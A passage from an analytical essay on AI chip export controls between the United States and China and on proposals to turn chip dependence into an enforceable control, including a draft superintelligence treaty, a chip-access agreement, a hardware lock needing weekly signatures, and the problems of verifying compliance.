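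Two of Huang's claims are wrong. He said the United States has a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else, but Epoch AI's figures for national shares imply that it has about seven times as much as China. He also equated China's 7-nanometre chips with Nvidia's Hopper generation, but TSMC makes Hopper chips with a newer process, and Nvidia's 7-nanometre chip was the older A100. Both errors make denial look less useful than it is, the first by making the American lead seem safe and the second by making Chinese chips seem nearly as good as Nvidia's.

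Patel objected that sales do not necessarily create dependence. Apple and Tesla sold their products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built competing phones and cars. Huang replied that people can change car brands easily but find it much harder to leave a computing platform. His argument is reasonable for small developers, who rely on ready-made software, but the largest developers can afford to switch. Anthropic, for example, already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

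### What China did before and after 2022

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022, and American sales had not led it to accept dependence. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic companies to supply 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already shipping a simple 7-nanometre chip in the summer of 2022.

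Most Chinese companies bought the best foreign products while they could. Fortune (2025) reported Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He was probably referring to Nvidia's own sales of advanced chips at that moment, since IDC still put its share at 34 percent in the first half of 2026. The fall was steep either way, and Huawei gained many of the customers Nvidia lost. Chinese chip factories also began to buy far more of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

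The controls therefore sped up self-sufficiency where Chinese suppliers already had a usable product and mainly lacked customers, as with etching machines and AI chips. They had much less effect on EUV machines, where a lack of experience is a bigger obstacle than a lack of demand.

The events of 2026 partly test whether renewed sales can restore dependence. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held back large-scale imports to rely less on American technology. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. This counts against the plan to get Chinese developers "addicted", because their government can keep them from buying. Huang could answer that Beijing became so cautious only because Washington had cut it off before. The evidence cannot rule this out, because no one can observe how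 Beijing would have acted since 2022 without the controls.

The same 600,000 chips give a rough idea of how much denial matters. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so together they have roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Adding them to the 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025 would have reduced the American lead from about 7 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1, a large gain for Chinese developers that would still have left them far behind in total.

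Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, even though Chinese chips trail by years. Whether that lead matters depends on how Americans use it. To show how a few months can help, Patel cited Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that American companies could fix their systems first. Huang preferred to talk with Chinese researchers and agree on what nobody should use AI for.

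The two sides disagree most about timing. Suppose the controls bring a commercial Chinese EUV machine forward by five years, from 2040 to 2035. If Amodei is right that the critical period falls within the next several years, this hardly matters, because both dates come after it. If the danger lasts for decades, the United States will have given up a chokepoint it could have used later. Pham and Scholten favour keeping China dependent because they expect the risk of war over Taiwan to be spread over many years, but they concede that someone who expects most of the danger soon could reasonably prefer denial.

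They are more confident that changing course every few months is a mistake. Export controls delay China only while they stay in force, and selling chips could create dependence only if buyers trusted the supply to last. By switching between the two, the United States has let chips through and also given China a reason to replace them.

Neither policy would stop a reckless project in the United States. Huang wants American developers to have the best chips first. Amodei lists AI companies, including his own, among the actors that could misuse powerful AI, but he proposes to restrain them through public scrutiny and limits on their ties to government. He does not suggest withholding chips from them.

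## Turning dependence into an agreed control

An agreed control deliberately uses a developer's dependence on suppliers. Governments settle in advance what the developer must do to keep receiving chips, who will check, and what will happen if it breaks the rules. Without such an agreement, dependence can still delay a developer, for example when TSMC's packaging lines are full or two governments are in a tariff dispute. But these delays are unrelated to how dangerous the project is, and they end when the factory expands or the dispute is settled.

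An agreement can also weaken the incentive to find substitutes. A Chinese company that American rules exclude because of its nationality cannot win back its supplier by behaving well, so it has a strong reason to turn to Huawei. A buyer that can keep its supply by accepting inspections has less reason to switch. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer, promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two recent proposals for AI borrow from it, and a third would build the control into the chip.

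### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with AI risk. They fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could wipe out humanity. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

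The United States and China would lead the treaty and form its Executive Council. The council could act only when both agreed, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries would join without a vote on the council, at least at first. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The treaty would count both training operations and chips:

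| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 operations | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

These limits are strict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single H100, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, five times the limit.

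Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared by its government. Scher and colleagues set this threshold to fit the training limits. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model unnoticed, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

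Inspectors would monitor the production of new processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until a declared data centre installed them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Treaty members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might later leave the treaty. The draft is stricter about machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can go on producing new ones. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines, which gives them a reason to join.

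The draft also bans research into better training methods and better AI chips. Without that ban, the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling until inspectors had to watch ordinary computers.

At declared data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the operator's work. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence agencies. If someone suspected a hidden site, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the order would need consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites.

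The same problem affects punishment. The council could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions only if both members agreed. As a last resort, the draft lets any member act alone against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence, by sabotaging it, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The attacker would have to act proportionately and explain the action publicly, and could not annex territory. The threat of such action might deter a small country. Between the United States and China, however, enforcement would ultimately depend on the threat of force, and the government most alarmed by ambiguous evidence could start a war, which would be another case of the unilateralist's curse.

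### Access to chips as a reward

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that needs fewer signatures and no military action. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would agree not to export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that fail to follow certain safety rules. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set those rules and check that each country enforced them on its own developers. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

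Under the agreement, each chip would have its own identification number, and companies would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. Auditors would later inspect sellers and data centres at random, and the last registered holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it.

Future chips could also help to prove where they are. A server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine can then answer in its place.

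A country that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied. Belfield argues that this would hurt because chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile. That is true for a developer trying to stay at the frontier, but one that only needs to reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability could carry on with the chips it had.

Belfield also argues that governments can control AI chips more easily than nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts many dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. If each manufacturer had an independent 50 percent chance of agreeing to sell, a buyer would have a 98 percent chance of finding a willing seller among six manufacturers, but only a 50 percent chance with one.

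This comparison describes the two industries as they are now, and it will no longer hold for older kinds of chip if they become as easy to make as basic centrifuges did. The agreement would constrain an importer such as Saudi Arabia far more than it would constrain the United States. Belfield would restrain American developers through domestic law instead, which works only as long as the US government supports it.

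Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home production, and that countries might resent it as they resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The paper describes chip smuggling as relatively small, but later estimates, such as 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, suggest that this was optimistic.

### A chip that needs three signatures

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests a way to pause AI everywhere at once. He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

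Manufacturers would add a small security chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each publish a digital signature every week. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but any device can check it. The security chip would let the hardware run for another week only if it received all three signatures.

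Each body would therefore have a veto over every machine that carried the lock. The signatures would be the same for all devices, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising the rest. Buterin wants this because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Random inspections would check that the hardware contained the lock. A pause would stop careful and reckless developers alike, so there would be no separate penalty for a violator.

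Requiring three signatures also creates a risk of accidental shutdowns. If each body had a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one unplanned halt in a year would be 14 percent. Requiring only two of the three would lower that to about 0.02 percent, but then no single body could stop a dangerous project.

The lock would also take years to become useful if only new hardware had it. Suppose computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new AI chip has the lock from now on. Locked chips would make up 90 percent of capacity after 2.4 years and 99 percent after 4.8 years, or somewhat sooner as older chips wore out. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

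### Could inspectors check compliance?

All three proposals require someone to track chips. Scher and Thiergart studied how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Scher also helped write the draft treaty, so their study is not an independent assessment of it, but they are frank about the difficulties.

Scher and Thiergart base their case for verification on the narrow supply chain. Fewer than 20 facilities make the processors for the newest AI chips, so inspectors could register chips there and follow them to data centres. If they also tracked critical equipment such as EUV machines, they could probably prevent secret production for years. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and several small ones may be able to train a model together.

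Inspectors also need to know enough about what the chips are doing to establish that the unexplained chip-hours could not add up to a banned run, but they do not have to see every calculation. By the draft treaty's figures, 10^24 operations take 16 H100s two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours every 90 days, so its operator would have to account for almost 99 percent of them. The operator would also have to keep the unexplained hours from adding up to a banned run over several quarters.

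One way to do this is to rerun a sample of the declared work. Another is to restrict the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry text to users, but it would be too slow for the chips to join efficiently in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart admit that most of the methods they describe need years of further research. Millions of AI chips are already in use with no central record of where they are. Existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments, and new ones with better protection would take at least two years to develop. Rerunning work to check it requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. Ordinary physical inspections could begin now, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most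 sensitive buildings.

### Chinese factories and existing chips

China's own supply chain is a serious problem for any agreement that leaves China out. Huawei's expected output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is 55,000 times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues address this by making China a founding member, so that inspectors would enter Chinese factories too. Belfield argues instead that Chinese self-sufficiency is years or even decades away. But as Chinese production grows, countries outside Belfield's agreement may gain another seller, and access to Western chips will become a weaker reward.

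New factories matter less to a builder who already has enough chips. Some people argue that governments need not look for these, because new chips will soon greatly outnumber them. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever share of the world's total they make up. The table combines their view of how easily governments could find a hidden cluster with the time it would need for a training run, assuming the same speed per chip as before:

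| Hidden H100s | How easy to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s might stay hidden and could exceed the treaty's limit in less than two weeks. It would need three years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, which is closer to the scale of today's largest models. The low limit leaves a safety margin, but better training methods would use it up, so the treaty needs its ban on research, which is much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

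### Building up and then leaving

A state could join an agreement, buy chips and machines while in good standing, and then withdraw, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and in that time to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or destroy them under supervision. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that had already decided to do so would probably not surrender its hardware first, so the clause mainly gives the other states a clear warning and an agreed reason to act.

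Restrictions that apply before anyone withdraws are more promising. The draft would limit sales of chipmaking machines, and the council could cap the world's annual chip production so that nobody accumulated a large surplus. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or members could keep important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner withdrew.

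Even with these restrictions, a member with working data centres could start a banned project quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the greater risk of keeping this hardware so that people can keep using today's AI.

Buterin's lock would do little against a state that withdrew, because the signatures that kept everyone else's chips running would also work on that state's chips. The three bodies could shut down its chips only by shutting down everyone's. Separate licences for each country would solve this, but they would also let the bodies favour some countries over others, which Buterin wants to prevent.

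### Who would hold the keys?

Anyone who can switch off dangerous AI projects might also use that power against political opponents or commercial rivals. Buterin's main protection is that the three bodies holding the keys could not single anyone out. Any one of them, or a government that controlled it, could still threaten to halt all AI unless its demands were met. A thief would need all three keys to keep hardware running during a pause, but destroying a single key could shut everything down. The bodies would therefore need secure backups, and each backup would be another copy that could be stolen.

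The draft treaty would give the most power to the United States and China, which could jointly deny chips to any other country and decide which research was legal. As rivals, they could use this power only where they agreed, but that would do little to protect a third country whose AI industry they both wanted to restrain. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers for repression. They reply that superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would threaten freedom far more, and they recommend narrow powers, shared control and openness. The strength of this reply depends on whether they are right that somebody will otherwise build superintelligence soon.

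Belfield's version concentrates power in the countries that make chips. Unless the agency that judges compliance is independent of them, those countries could withhold chips to protect their own companies and call it a safety measure.

### What governments have accepted so far

The United States and China have accepted a few of the steps that could prepare for a treaty. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues had listed AI hotlines between the two governments among these steps.

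On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions would work.

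Governments can share testing methods and warn each other of accidents without counting their chips or admitting foreign inspectors. Belfield's proposal could build on the export controls that the chipmaking countries already coordinate, but those countries would have to judge buyers by conduct instead of nationality.
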